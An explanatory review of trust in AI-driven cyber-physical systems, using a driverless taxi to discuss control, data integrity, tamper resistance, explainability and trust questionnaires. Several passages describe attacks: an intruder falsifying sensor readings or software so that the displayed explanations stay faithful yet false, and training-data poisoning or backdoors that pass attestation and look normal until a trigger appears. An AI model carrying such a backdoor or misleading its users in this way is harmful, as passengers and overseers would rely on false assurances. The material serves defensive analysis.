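# Control, data integrity and tamper resistance as grounds for trusting AI-driven cyber-physical systems

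## What it means to trust a machine that acts on the world

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense physical processes, make decisions about them and act on them. Driverless cars, factory robots and power grids are examples, and *Remotely seeing is believing* (Jin, Xiao and Hyde, 2026) notes that a pedometer is one too. NIST, the US government's standards institute, includes people among the parts of such a system, along with digital, analog and physical components. The term overlaps heavily with "Internet of Things", and some writers use the two interchangeably.

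Artificial intelligence adds learning. In an older machine such as an anti-lock brake, engineers write the rule that links each wheel-speed reading to a brake command, and another engineer can read the rule and work out what the brake will do. For a driverless car, engineers train models on large numbers of examples. The trained software turns camera images into a list of objects (learned perception) and uses that list to steer and brake (learned decisions). Its behaviour depends on millions of numerical values that nobody can read as rules, so engineers can test only a sample of what it might do. Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* that good brakes are only a precondition for trusting a car in which a decision-making unit, instead of a person, chooses when to apply them.

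### A driverless taxi and three of its properties

A driverless taxi might have cameras, radar and a satellite receiver, a learned driving model that chooses speed and direction, a remote channel through which the company sends software updates, and a stop button in the cabin. The passenger can see the button and feel the ride, but she can observe almost nothing else that matters to her safety.

**Behavioural control** lets people or simpler mechanisms keep an autonomous machine within set limits, stop it or override it. Its forms include a stop button, a speed cap and a runtime monitor, which is a simple, checked component that watches a complex controller and takes over when a safety limit is near. The taxi's monitor might only compare the gap ahead with the car's stopping distance. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, that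 distance is 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres. If the gap shrinks towards that figure, the monitor brakes, whatever the driving model has chosen. The monitor is useful because its rule is small enough for an engineer to check completely.

The monitor is only as reliable as the distance reading it receives, so it depends on **data integrity**, which means that nobody has altered readings, commands or records without authority. **Software integrity** means that the code and model running on a device are the ones that someone with authority approved. The company can check this remotely by attestation, a procedure that proves to another party which software a device is running. Hoppe and colleagues report that safety specialists also count a state degraded by a fault as an improper alteration, so integrity can be lost without malice.

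A system can have both kinds of integrity and still be wrong. If someone covers a stop sign with a sticker, the camera image can reach the driving model intact and still mislead it. Engineers treat this as a problem of robustness, the ability to function properly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. An approved update can also contain a mistake, and software integrity then guarantees that every taxi in the fleet has it.

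**Tamper resistance** is the difficulty of altering a device, its software or its data. Tamper evidence means only that an alteration leaves a detectable trace, such as a broken seal on a sensor housing. Integrity describes the taxi's current state, not how hard that state would be to change, so a taxi with little tamper resistance may still be intact because nobody has tried to alter it.

The properties depend on one another. If the stop button sends its signal through the main computer, it works only as long as the software on that computer is sound. A button with its own circuit to the brakes does not depend on that software, but the passenger cannot tell which kind she has.

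Much of the writing on trust concentrates instead on explainability, or how well people can be told why a system did what it did in terms they understand. Hoppe and colleagues also describe it as a bridge between what engineers build and what passengers perceive. The taxi might display "slowing for a cyclist". That helps if the message is true, but the message is also data, and an intruder who can change the driving software may be able to change it too. Control and integrity can exist even when the passenger understands nothing about how the car works.

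### Trustworthiness, trust and the match between them

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system does what the people relying on it need, whatever they believe about it. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of how trustworthy the system is. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. A man may judge a self-driving taxi trustworthy on the whole but still not trust it enough to put his daughter in it on an icy night.

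Writers use "trusted" and "trustworthy" in different senses. Hoppe and colleagues describe trustworthiness in engineering as a set of measurable technical properties, whereas many social scientists study how trustworthy an observer judges something to be. Hoppe and colleagues also give a usage from the security engineer Ross Anderson, in which a "trusted" system is one whose failure can break the security policy and a "trustworthy" system is one that won't fail. In this usage, a badly made update server is still a trusted component because the fleet depends on it.

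Reliance is different again because it is a behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, a review whose terms are used in much later research on trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) describe a chain: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a passenger may distrust a taxi but take it because the last bus has gone. The number of rides people take is therefore a poor measure of trust.

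Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, which may lead to misuse, and distrust as trust that falls short of it, which may lead to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and gave up part of the benefit. For automated driving, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) sets a high standard, under which trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

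Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A passenger whose trust has poor resolution trusts an excellent taxi and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A passenger whose trust is specific might trust the taxi to keep its lane in daylight but not in snow, or trust the stop button more than the driving model.

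More trust is therefore a doubtful goal on its own. Jin and colleagues say they want methods that may increase trust, because if automated cars become safer than human drivers, wider adoption would save lives. This argument works where people trust a system less than it deserves, but the same methods do harm where people already trust it too much. A company might well raise passengers' trust by fitting its taxis with a stop button connected to nothing, but none of that added trust would be warranted.

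### Two models of what trust rests on

Most studies of trust in machines draw on one of two models, the older of which describes trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Three perceived qualities of the other party support trust. Ability is skill in a specific domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, so a skilled and honest manager may still have no particular goodwill towards a given employee.

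Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust is hard to apply to a driverless taxi because it covers only a party whom others perceive to act "with volition". Some philosophers also hold that trust, unlike reliance, can end in betrayal as well as disappointment, and it is not obvious that a car can betray anyone. Lee and See avoid the difficulty by defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and by allowing the agent to be a machine. Alternatively, the passenger may really trust the company, or the authority that certified the car. Hoppe and colleagues raise that possibility without settling it, and expect the object of trust to shift as the technology spreads. People who are asked about "the taxi" in a questionnaire may therefore be answering about the car, the company or the authority.

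The clause about monitoring and control raises a deeper problem for anyone who regards control as a ground for trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that control mechanisms can produce cooperation without trust because they remove the risk that makes trust necessary. By that reasoning, a stop button lets a passenger ride with less trust in the driving model but gives her no reason to trust it. The conflict eases once we specify what she is trusting. If it is the driving model alone, the button is a substitute for trust. If it is the whole taxi, the button is one of the taxi's capabilities, and she is still vulnerable because she has to notice danger in time and the button has to work. So an experiment in which people ride more willingly with a stop button does not by itself show that they think better of the driving.

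Lee and See's model replaces the personal qualities in the earlier model with kinds of information about a machine. Performance, which corresponds to ability, is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process, which corresponds to integrity, is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose, which corresponds to benevolence, is why its designers built it and whether its present use stays within what they intended. Lee and See also argue that people infer one kind from another, for instance a sound mechanism from a good record, and that trust based on several kinds tends to be sturdier than trust based on one.

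In these models, "integrity" refers to character rather than unaltered data. Mayer and colleagues connect it with what the philosopher Lynne McFall called moral integrity. **Moral integrity** is the honesty and principle that a person ascribes to a system or its maker. Hoppe and colleagues use the word in both senses and acknowledge that the two differ. Either kind of integrity can exist without the other. For example, an intruder may falsify the position data of a taxi run by an honest company. When survey respondents agree that an automated system "has integrity", they are very likely judging its honesty, and their answer does not show whether anyone has checked its software.

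Lee and See's table of what earlier researchers had found trust to rest on has no entry for resistance to tampering, so the taxi's three properties have to be placed using the definitions of performance, process and purpose. Behavioural control belongs mostly to performance, because it concerns what the car does, such as stopping on command every time. The limits within which the controller must stay are also a fact about process. Data and software integrity belong to process, because they establish that the approved algorithms are running on genuine readings. They also support every inference from the past to the future, since a million safe kilometres are evidence about tomorrow's ride only if tomorrow's software is the software that drove them or a tested successor. Tamper resistance fits best under purpose, because a taxi under an intruder's command no longer serves its designers' intent,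 however well it drives. The fit is loose, though, because designers with good intentions can still build a device that is easy to open.

### Trust before the ride and during it

A second review, *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), divides trust by its source. It covers 101 papers containing 127 eligible studies, all experiments in which people used an automated system to reach some goal, and sorts the variation it found in trust into three layers.

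Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. For drivers, *Trust in automated vehicles* lists overtaking, weather, light, road conditions and the user's own self-confidence among the influences. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. Its initial part exists before first use, and its dynamic part forms during use.

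A person can be disposed to trust without being gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. One experiment is not conclusive, but it is evidence against treating a high dispositional score as a sign of overtrust.

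The layers also suggest how each property could affect a passenger's trust. She can press the stop button and feel the taxi slow down, so control can shape her dynamic learned trust. Unless something goes visibly wrong, she has no way to feel whether the software is intact, so data integrity and tamper resistance can affect her trust only through what others have told her, such as a news report, a certificate or the company's reputation. That is mostly initial learned trust, and it can be quite wrong without any ride correcting it.

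Some studies of the three properties observe the machine, for example by feeding a vehicle false position signals and recording whether it leaves its lane. Others observe the person, by asking passengers how far they would rely on the taxi or by watching when they reach for the button. Jin and colleagues took the second approach, showing about 80 people videos of such systems performing well or badly. The viewers' trust changed even though they had never encountered the systems in person and the videos had no effect on the systems themselves. To tell whether someone's trust is calibrated, a researcher needs both kinds of observation for the same system.

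## What theory says beyond explanation

To compare people's trust in a machine with the machine's trustworthiness, engineers first have to decide what to check in the machine. For this they use taxonomies that divide trustworthiness into separate properties. The taxonomies are mostly consistent on safety and security but much less so on control, which several of them leave out.

### Where four taxonomies put control, integrity and tampering

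Experts drafted two of the taxonomies from what they already knew. An open group from industry, universities and government, which started in 2014, wrote NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The framework is not an official NIST position. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) connects existing taxonomies from research on dependable computing, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI.

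The other two started from literature searches. *Model-based Trustworthiness Evaluation of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini, 2024) counted which properties researchers had evaluated in automated factories. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues) drew on 128 works to propose a core of nine characteristics. Five of them (validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience) make up a system's ability to do its job. The remaining four (transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability) make up assessability, or how far people can check that ability.

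| Taxonomy | Behavioural control | Integrity | Tampering | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Outside trustworthiness, under "functional" and "boundaries" | Part of security | Part of security, but seals and locks come under "functional" | No entry |
| Flammini and colleagues | No entry; usability comes closest | An attribute of dependability and of security | A threat to the attributes | Part of assessability and of trustworthy AI |
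| Zahid and colleagues | No entry | An attribute in its own right | A matter of security | No entry |
| Máté and colleagues | No entry | Part of security | Part of security | Part of assessability |

In the NIST framework, "controllability" covers both a machine's control over physical things and the ability to modify the machine. A taxi's control over its brakes and a company's control over its taxi therefore share one entry, while who has authority to control the taxi belongs to another group. The drafters devised the groups to organise engineering work and warn that they overlap, so the grouping does not show that they thought control irrelevant to trust.

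They also give a formal rule for combining concerns. If one concern requires a set of properties C₁ and another requires C₂, a system subject to both must have every property in the union, C₁ ∪ C₂. Engineers still have to find out whether one device can satisfy them all. For example, security might require the taxi to ignore a stop command from anyone who has not proved their identity, while safety might require it to obey a bystander at once. NIST's *Exploring the Dimensions of Trustworthiness* notes that working on one of these concerns in isolation can damage another.

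The Karlsruhe proposal leaves out control, perhaps because Máté and colleagues define autonomous systems as ones that function without explicit human control. They treat privacy and fairness as requirements on what a system should do, which become part of validity once someone adopts them. "Stops on command" could be added as another such requirement, but a designer who never writes it down can score well without meeting it.

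Máté and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner as their worked example. For ordinary users, they remove safety, security and accountability from the list, arguing that users largely don't consider them, and add privacy because some models carry cameras. But keeping camera footage private depends on security. The shortened list may describe what users care about, but users can't judge from it whether the device deserves their trust. Máté and colleagues also want to check that trustworthiness scores correlate with people's perceived trust. If people overlook security, a score could pass that test because it leaves out security too. They acknowledge that the model still needs empirical validation.

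In their factory study, Zahid and colleagues narrowed 959 search results to 44 studies, although the steps they describe would leave 46. Of the properties that these studies evaluated, safety accounted for 19%, security as a whole for 18%, availability for 11%, integrity for 7% and confidentiality for 6%. Safety ranks first of these, but security and its three traditional components total 42%, so the ranking depends on whether they are grouped together.

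The 7% figure also depends on the search. Every result had to contain "trust", "dependability", "resilience", "security" or "safety", and no search term covered explainability, override or human control. The study included only evaluations that use models of a factory, such as diagrams of how an attack could spread, and it defined integrity broadly enough to include the accuracy of data. So the 7% measures how often one group of researchers evaluated something under that name, not how much integrity matters. A companion survey by Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini, *Trustworthiness-Related Risks in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, kept 46 of 972 articles and found very little research on the AI components of factories and very few studies that included a person in the loop. Unlike a list drafted by experts, a count of publications can reveal this kind of neglect.

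### The case for explanation, and what it assumes

Flammini and colleagues regard explainability as a fundamental feature of a trustworthy autonomous system, for reasons that don't depend on making passengers feel better. Learned software can behave like a black box that engineers struggle to predict and authorities struggle to certify. Good explanations let engineers assess a model, anticipate some failures before they cause serious harm, and investigate accidents. In the dependability taxonomy, explanation therefore belongs among the means of finding and forecasting faults.

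Hoppe and colleagues also argue, on ethical grounds, that people should be able to make an informed choice about riding in an autonomous vehicle, and that nobody should persuade them to trust a "magical black box". On this view, a lack of trust calls for communication that responds to each person's needs in the situation. Máté and colleagues report a more modest position from earlier work, that explanations make a system's behaviour easier to predict but don't make the system itself more dependable.

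All of this assumes that the explanation describes the right software working on the right data. Widely used tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of an input influenced a model's output. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output shifts and fits a simple formula to the results. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model got from its input to its output. It can therefore be faithful even when the input misrepresents the actual road or the model isn't the version the company approved.

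Suppose the taxi is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a stopping distance of about 19 metres, and a van is standing 12 metres ahead. An intruder changes the distance reading to 40 metres. The taxi drives on and displays "not braking: gap of 40 m exceeds stopping distance of 19 m". The explanation is faithful because it reports exactly what the software computed, but the gap it reports is false.

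Now suppose the intruder leaves the reading alone and edits the software to assume that the brakes can slow the car by 12 metres per second every second instead of 6. The computed stopping distance falls to 15² / (2 × 12), or about 9 metres, and the display reads "gap of 12 m exceeds stopping distance of 9 m". This message accurately reports what the software computed, but nobody approved that software. If the intruder alters the component that writes the messages, the display may not even match the computation.

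To get from "the display shows a clear road" to "the road is clear", the passenger must therefore also assume that nobody has altered the readings (data integrity) and that the approved software is running (software integrity). These assumptions are still not enough, because a dirty sensor can send a wrong reading that nobody has altered.

Attacks on training are harder to handle. Flammini and colleagues list poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, the learning algorithm or the model, and backdoors, which an attacker can exploit later with a special pattern in the data. If an attacker corrupts the training data before the company approves the model, attestation will still correctly confirm that the taxi is running the approved model. Explanations of the everyday behaviour of a model with a backdoor may also look normal until the special pattern appears.

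### When an explanation exposes an alteration

Defenders of explainability can reasonably reply that an explanation can expose an attack. A passenger who reads "gap of 40 m" while a van fills the windscreen knows something is wrong. An engineer who asks why a model mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign may find that a sticker in one corner had nearly all the influence on the result.

Both could compare the explanation with something independent, either the view ahead or knowledge of which parts of a sign matter. They were also paying attention, and the intruder had not changed the component that delivered the explanation. The check fails without these conditions. A passenger who is asleep will not notice the false gap, and an alert one will probably miss a reading that is wrong by 2 metres instead of 28. Flammini and colleagues note that attackers can also change inputs in ways people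 can't perceive.

Even under good conditions, an odd explanation is much stronger evidence that data was altered than a normal-looking one is that data is intact. Suppose, for illustration, that explanations look odd on 10% of rides with altered data and on 1% of rides with intact data. An odd explanation then multiplies the odds of an alteration by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. If those odds were 1 to 1,000, they become 1 to 100, so an alteration is still unlikely but worth investigating. A normal-looking explanation multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, and hardly changes them. An attacker who takes care to produce plausible explanations will also make the check less able to detect alterations.

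Openness also weakens tamper resistance. Flammini and colleagues call for a balance between transparency and the protection of companies' algorithms, since outsiders can reverse-engineer a model from its inputs and outputs. Their concern is intellectual property, but the same knowledge would help an attacker.

Control depends on information too. A stop button with its own circuit works whatever the display shows, but a passenger who believes a false display has no reason to press it. Integrity can't replace explanation, because unaltered software may still be bad. Engineers who study explanations before approving a model may discover this, and software integrity then ensures that the model they studied is the one on the road.

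### How people judge what they cannot see

Passengers cannot check either premise, so they have to rely on cues. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) models how they do this by adapting psychological theories of how people judge one another. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so people infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. They likewise infer a system's actual trustworthiness from cues such as its outputs, an accuracy figure in a manual, an explanation or a company's logo. *Towards Warranted Trust* (Schlicker and Langer, 2021) presented an earlier version of the model.

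An accurate judgement requires four things. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it is connected with actual trustworthiness, and it must be available to the person judging. That person must then detect it and utilise it, which means interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight. Each step can fail:

- A human-like design tells people nothing about capability, because any designer can add one, yet it may strongly affect their judgement.
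- The quality of the training data is relevant, but users may have no access to it.
- A company may publish the information behind a link so faint that nobody notices it.
- Lay people tend to give a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale tests.

Schlicker and colleagues also define actual trustworthiness relative to the standards of the person relying on the system. In their example, two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, want a skin-cancer detector to be right at least 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets only the first patient's standard. They picture each person's standards as a checklist, where the person ticks a box, crosses it or leaves it empty when uncertain.

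Behavioural control provides the best cues of the three properties, since a passenger can try the stop button herself. But this cue is less relevant than it seems, because trying the button on a normal day shows only that it works while the taxi's software is sound. The button might still fail after an intrusion, when it matters most whether it has a separate circuit or runs through the main computer.

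The passenger can detect almost nothing about data integrity, because a genuine reading and a well-forged one look the same on the display. A smooth ride and a tidy screen are available and easy to notice, but they have little bearing on whether anyone has altered the data, so if she ticks the box because the ride was smooth, she has used an irrelevant cue. Software integrity is similar, except that attestation can create a relevant cue for the company's engineers. Tamper resistance is also hard to judge, because an unbroken seal is some evidence that nobody has opened a sensor housing but doesn't show how hard the housing would be to open.

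An explanation is also a cue, and the false display of a 40-metre gap shows how easily it can mislead. The passenger has access to the display, notices it and reads it correctly, but her judgement is still wrong because the intruder has stopped the message from reflecting actual conditions on the road.

People have to judge hidden properties from what Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues, which come from other people's assessments of the system. For example, a designer publishes test results, a certification body uses them to issue a label, and a passenger sees the label. This saves effort, since few passengers could audit the system themselves, but errors can enter at every stage. A designer may report only overall accuracy, and a certifier may apply standards that the passenger doesn't share. Some cues are deliberately false, and Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data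 in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

Their paper is conceptual and contains no new data, so it can't show how often people make these mistakes. It does yield a testable prediction. If researchers change a system's integrity without changing any cue, people's trust should stay the same, and if they change only what people hear about its integrity, trust should change.

### Technical trustworthiness and social trust

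That prediction bears on a problem Hoppe and colleagues find in engineering research. Engineers often assume that improving the technical properties they measure will affect people's trust, while social scientists find that trust depends heavily on individual judgements of a vehicle's ability, benevolence and moral integrity. It is often unclear how the measured properties affect trust and how anyone could test the assumption.

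Hoppe and colleagues based this view on relevant publications they selected by hand from more than 200. Their review is good evidence that the two research traditions define their subjects differently, but it doesn't measure how far people's trust in vehicles differs from the trust those vehicles deserve. They also find a gap within engineering, because ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable by society's moral concepts but leaves open how a design team should turn those concepts into requirements.

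Prior attitudes are part of the proposed explanation for the gap. People who already believe that autonomous cars are dangerous may give little weight to signs that the cars are useful, much as people who distrust governments may dismiss scientific information about vaccines. They receive the evidence but discount it, which in the cue model is a failure of utilisation that better communication might help to correct.

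With integrity and tamper resistance, passengers usually have no evidence to discount in the first place. A company that makes its sensors much harder to open can tell a passenger so, but a dishonest company could say the same without changing its sensors. She would have the same grounds for trust in both cases, so communication can match her trust to the taxi's actual protection only if someone who can inspect the sensors is able to expose a false claim.

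## What people say in surveys, and how their trust is measured

Passengers who can't inspect a taxi's sensors or software can still say how much they trust it, and researchers collect such answers with questionnaires. How much researchers can learn from them about control, data integrity or tamper resistance depends on the statements people respond to. In two of the best-known questionnaires, almost none of the statements concern these properties.

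### What the standard questionnaires cover

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) created the scale that researchers use most often to measure trust in automated systems. Respondents rate 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers then reverse the scores of the five negative statements and average all 12 scores.

Körber developed a 19-statement questionnaire for automated driving. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, gives his definition of trust in its entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). The definition closely follows the one by Mayer and colleagues, including in the clause "irrespective of the ability to monitor or to intervene". Körber therefore did not set out to measure control.

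The statements in the two questionnaires can be sorted by subject:

| Subject of the statements | Jian scale | Körber questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, competence or harm | 3 | 6 |
| Honesty or intentions | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding and predictability | 0 | 4 |
| Security | 1 | 0 |
| Control by a person | 0 | 0 |
| Altered data or software, or tampering | 0 | 0 |
| General trust or wariness | 3 | 5 |
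| Familiarity | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 19 |

The Jian scale's only statement about security, "The system provides security", is ambiguous because it could mean that the system protects people or that the system is itself protected against tampering. A passenger might agree with it because the taxi makes her feel safe, without considering whether it could be hacked. The scale also includes "The system has integrity", but the surrounding statements, about deception and underhand behaviour, suggest that this means moral integrity.

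Körber's questionnaire includes the item "A system malfunction is likely". A passenger who feared an intruder and one who feared a worn-out sensor might well both agree with it, and their answers would look the same.

Because of these gaps, Körber's questionnaire measures the benefit of explanation more directly than the benefit of control. If a carmaker adds a display that explains the car's decisions, passengers can report the benefit under "I was able to understand why things happened". If it adds a stop button, no statement covers it, so the button can raise the score only by changing answers about something else, such as reliability. Studies that use this questionnaire might therefore find a larger effect for explanation than for control partly because of what the questionnaire covers.

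Reviewers for the database also checked how well the developers had documented their work. The Jian scale met 6 of 13 guidelines and Körber's questionnaire met 8. Jian and colleagues had tested single words rather than full statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements before publication. Körber added two items after his analysis. A low rating leaves more for later researchers to check, but it doesn't prove that a scale works badly.

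### One score for different failings

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath, Lack and colleagues carried out some of those checks on the Jian scale. In each of two studies, 270 people in the United States read a short story about one of three AI applications, one of which was a self-driving car, and then rated the application. In the first study, the application performed its task either well or badly. In the second, the stories varied its "integrity", which McGrath and colleagues describe as operating fairly and in line with the user's goals.

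The printed example is a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. In the low-integrity version, companies have paid to appear at the top of its list, nobody tells the user, and he ends up paying more than he needs to. In the high-integrity version, sponsorship has no influence on the list. The versions differ in moral integrity. Nobody has tampered with the low-integrity assistant, and its data and software may be exactly as its maker approved them.

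For the self-driving car, the average trust score was 2.95 out of 7 after a story of poor performance and 4.55 after one of good performance. It was 3.03 for low integrity and 4.78 for high integrity. Both gaps are about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for research of this kind. The scale is clearly sensitive to bad news about a machine, but its scores are much the same for poor performance and low integrity.

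McGrath and colleagues also made a short version from the three statements that performed best in their analysis. These cover confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. None is about integrity, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that users put performance first when evaluating AI. The omission may also result from the selection method, which favoured statements that correlated most strongly with the total score and with people's intention to use the system. Broad statements have an advantage on both measures.

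A further test supports this second reading. About 90 people rated the phone-plan assistant on the short version, and the average was 2.92 when it had hidden its sponsors and 5.30 when it had no sponsors. The three statements don't mention honesty, so people who learn one bad thing about a system apparently mark it down on everything. If passengers gave a hacked taxi a low score, a researcher could not tell from that score whether they were worried about the hacking, the driving or the company.

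A statistical analysis split the statements into two groups, but by negative and positive wording rather than by performance and integrity. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed scoring alone could have produced this pattern.

### Answers and actions

Questionnaires are only one way to measure trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. A behavioural measure might be how often an operator follows a machine's advice, how long the operator leaves the automation on, or where a driver's hands are when a collision alert sounds. Physiological measures are bodily signals such as heart rate.

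People's answers to trust questionnaires often don't match their behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it. The correlation across people was quite low on average, so those who trusted a machine more did not necessarily depend on it more. This fits Lee and See's account, in which trust is an attitude that leads to behaviour only when circumstances allow. Trust could still affect what a given person does. For example, everyone might rely less on a machine after it fails, even if the most trusting people are not the ones who rely on it most.

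McGrath and colleagues found a much closer link between trust and intention. Scores on the Jian scale, together with a few other variables, accounted for at least 70% of the variation in people's intention to use each application. But participants stated their intentions in the same survey, minutes after rating their trust, and the applications existed only in stories. McGrath and colleagues say researchers still need to test the scale against actual behaviour.

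Behaviour can also be an ambiguous measure of trust, especially trust based on control. A passenger who presses the stop button shows that she distrusts the driving at that moment but trusts the button. A passenger who never presses it may trust the car, doubt that the button works, or not be paying attention. Trust based on data integrity and tamper resistance is hard to measure from behaviour because passengers can do almost nothing that reveals it. They can refuse a ride after hearing about a hack, but nothing they do during a normal ride depends on whether the car's position data are genuine.

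Asking people about trust may also change what they do next. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) call this the question-behaviour effect and designed an experiment to look for it in people making decisions with AI help. If the effect is real, a questionnaire given halfway through a ride may change the reliance that the researcher wants to observe in the second half.

### Trust in machines seen on video

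Jin and colleagues combined several kinds of self-report in their study of people watching videos of cyber-physical systems. They recruited 83 adults through flyers on their university campus and social media advertisements, and offered each a $30 gift card for completing two sessions a week apart. Seventy-five completed both. In the first session, participants watched 30 minutes of automated vehicles that either drove well or made mistakes, such as changing into the wrong lane or turning into traffic. In the second, they watched a power plant or a robotic assembly line operating properly. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a combination of videos.

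Before and after each video, participants rated 18 statements on a five-point scale. Jin and colleagues adapted the statements from existing questionnaires and grouped them under Lee and See's categories of performance, process and purpose. They left out the word "trust" so that people would judge the machine's behaviour rather than their own idea of trust. The statements referred to "AVs" (automated vehicles) in general, not to a particular model or company.

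The questionnaire had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.937. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of statements, and 0.70 is the usual minimum. If all the statements vary equally, it depends only on their number, k, and on the average correlation between them, r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With 18 statements, an alpha of 0.937 requires an average correlation of about 0.45. Six statements with the same average correlation would reach only 0.83, so the high figure is partly due to the questionnaire's length. Alpha shows that the answers are correlated, but not that they measure trust rather than, say, a general liking for the machine. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their questionnaire on an independent sample.

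Their results appear below as rank-biserial correlations. This statistic is 1 if everyone's score moves in the same direction and 0 if rises and falls balance out, with larger changes counting for more.

| First video | Second video | People completing both | Trust in first session | Trust in second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars driving badly | Power plant | 20 | Fell (0.90) | Rose (0.71) |
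| Cars driving badly | Assembly line | 17 | Fell (0.88) | Rose (1.00) |
| Cars driving well | Power plant | 17 | No significant change (0.40) | Rose (0.76) |
| Cars driving well | Assembly line | 21 | Rose (0.99) | Rose (0.86) |

The group that was the exception in the first session included a participant who gave nearly the lowest possible ratings after watching cars drive well. Without that person, the rise was still just short of significance (p = 0.074). When Jin and colleagues pooled the two groups that had seen good driving, the rise was clear even with the outlier included.

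These correlations measure how consistently people's scores changed in one direction, but not by how much. Total scores on 18 five-point statements can range from 18 to 90, and if everyone's total in a group dropped by just one point, that group would also get a correlation of 1.

During the videos, participants clicked on an emotion every five minutes, and their choices followed the same pattern. Those watching bad driving soon chose mostly negative emotions, while those watching good driving moved towards positive ones. Participants also typed answers to three questions, none of them about override or hacking. The questions covered how well the system did its job, how easy its operation was to understand, and whether its designers had people's safety in mind.

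At the start of the second session, a week later, the four groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the new system, the power plant or assembly line. Jin and colleagues had expected people who had watched cars fail to trust it less, but by the end of the session those people tended to trust it more than the others did. Jin and colleagues suggest a contrast effect, in which a bad first experience lowers expectations and makes an ordinary performance look better.

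The evidence for a contrast effect is mixed. Only two of the four reported comparisons are between groups that watched the same second video. Among people who watched the assembly line, those who had earlier seen bad driving ended with significantly higher trust (p = 0.004), but there was no significant difference among those who watched the power plant (p = 0.745). With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

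The rise in trust during the second session is also hard to interpret. Every group saw a machine working properly, and every group's trust rose, so part of the rise might come from answering the same questions again. The first session doesn't have this problem, because repetition can't explain why trust rose in one condition and fell in the other.

About 70% of the participants were students and about half were aged 18 to 26, so their starting levels of trust may not be typical. Participants could also read one another's comments and see which emotions others had chosen. Jin and colleagues argue that this may have amplified the effect of the videos but can't have created it, since the groups moved in opposite directions under the same conditions. Their argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect on someone watching alone is still unknown. They plan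 a study to measure it.

Jin and colleagues call this process trust calibration, but their data can't show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated. Both sets of clips were about the same technology, and people's trust in it rose or fell depending on which clips the researchers selected. At most one of those shifts can have brought viewers' trust closer to the level automated vehicles deserve. Viewers can learn little about how often mistakes happen from watching half an hour of selected ones.

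Viewers also can't tell from the videos why a car drives badly. A car that turns into traffic looks the same whether its model is poor or an intruder has falsified its position. To find out whether the cause matters to people, researchers have to tell them about an attack, as some have done in simulator studies.

### What the public says about driverless vehicles

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, so most answers in population surveys reflect how much people trust the cars before first using one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey of US adults, 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable.

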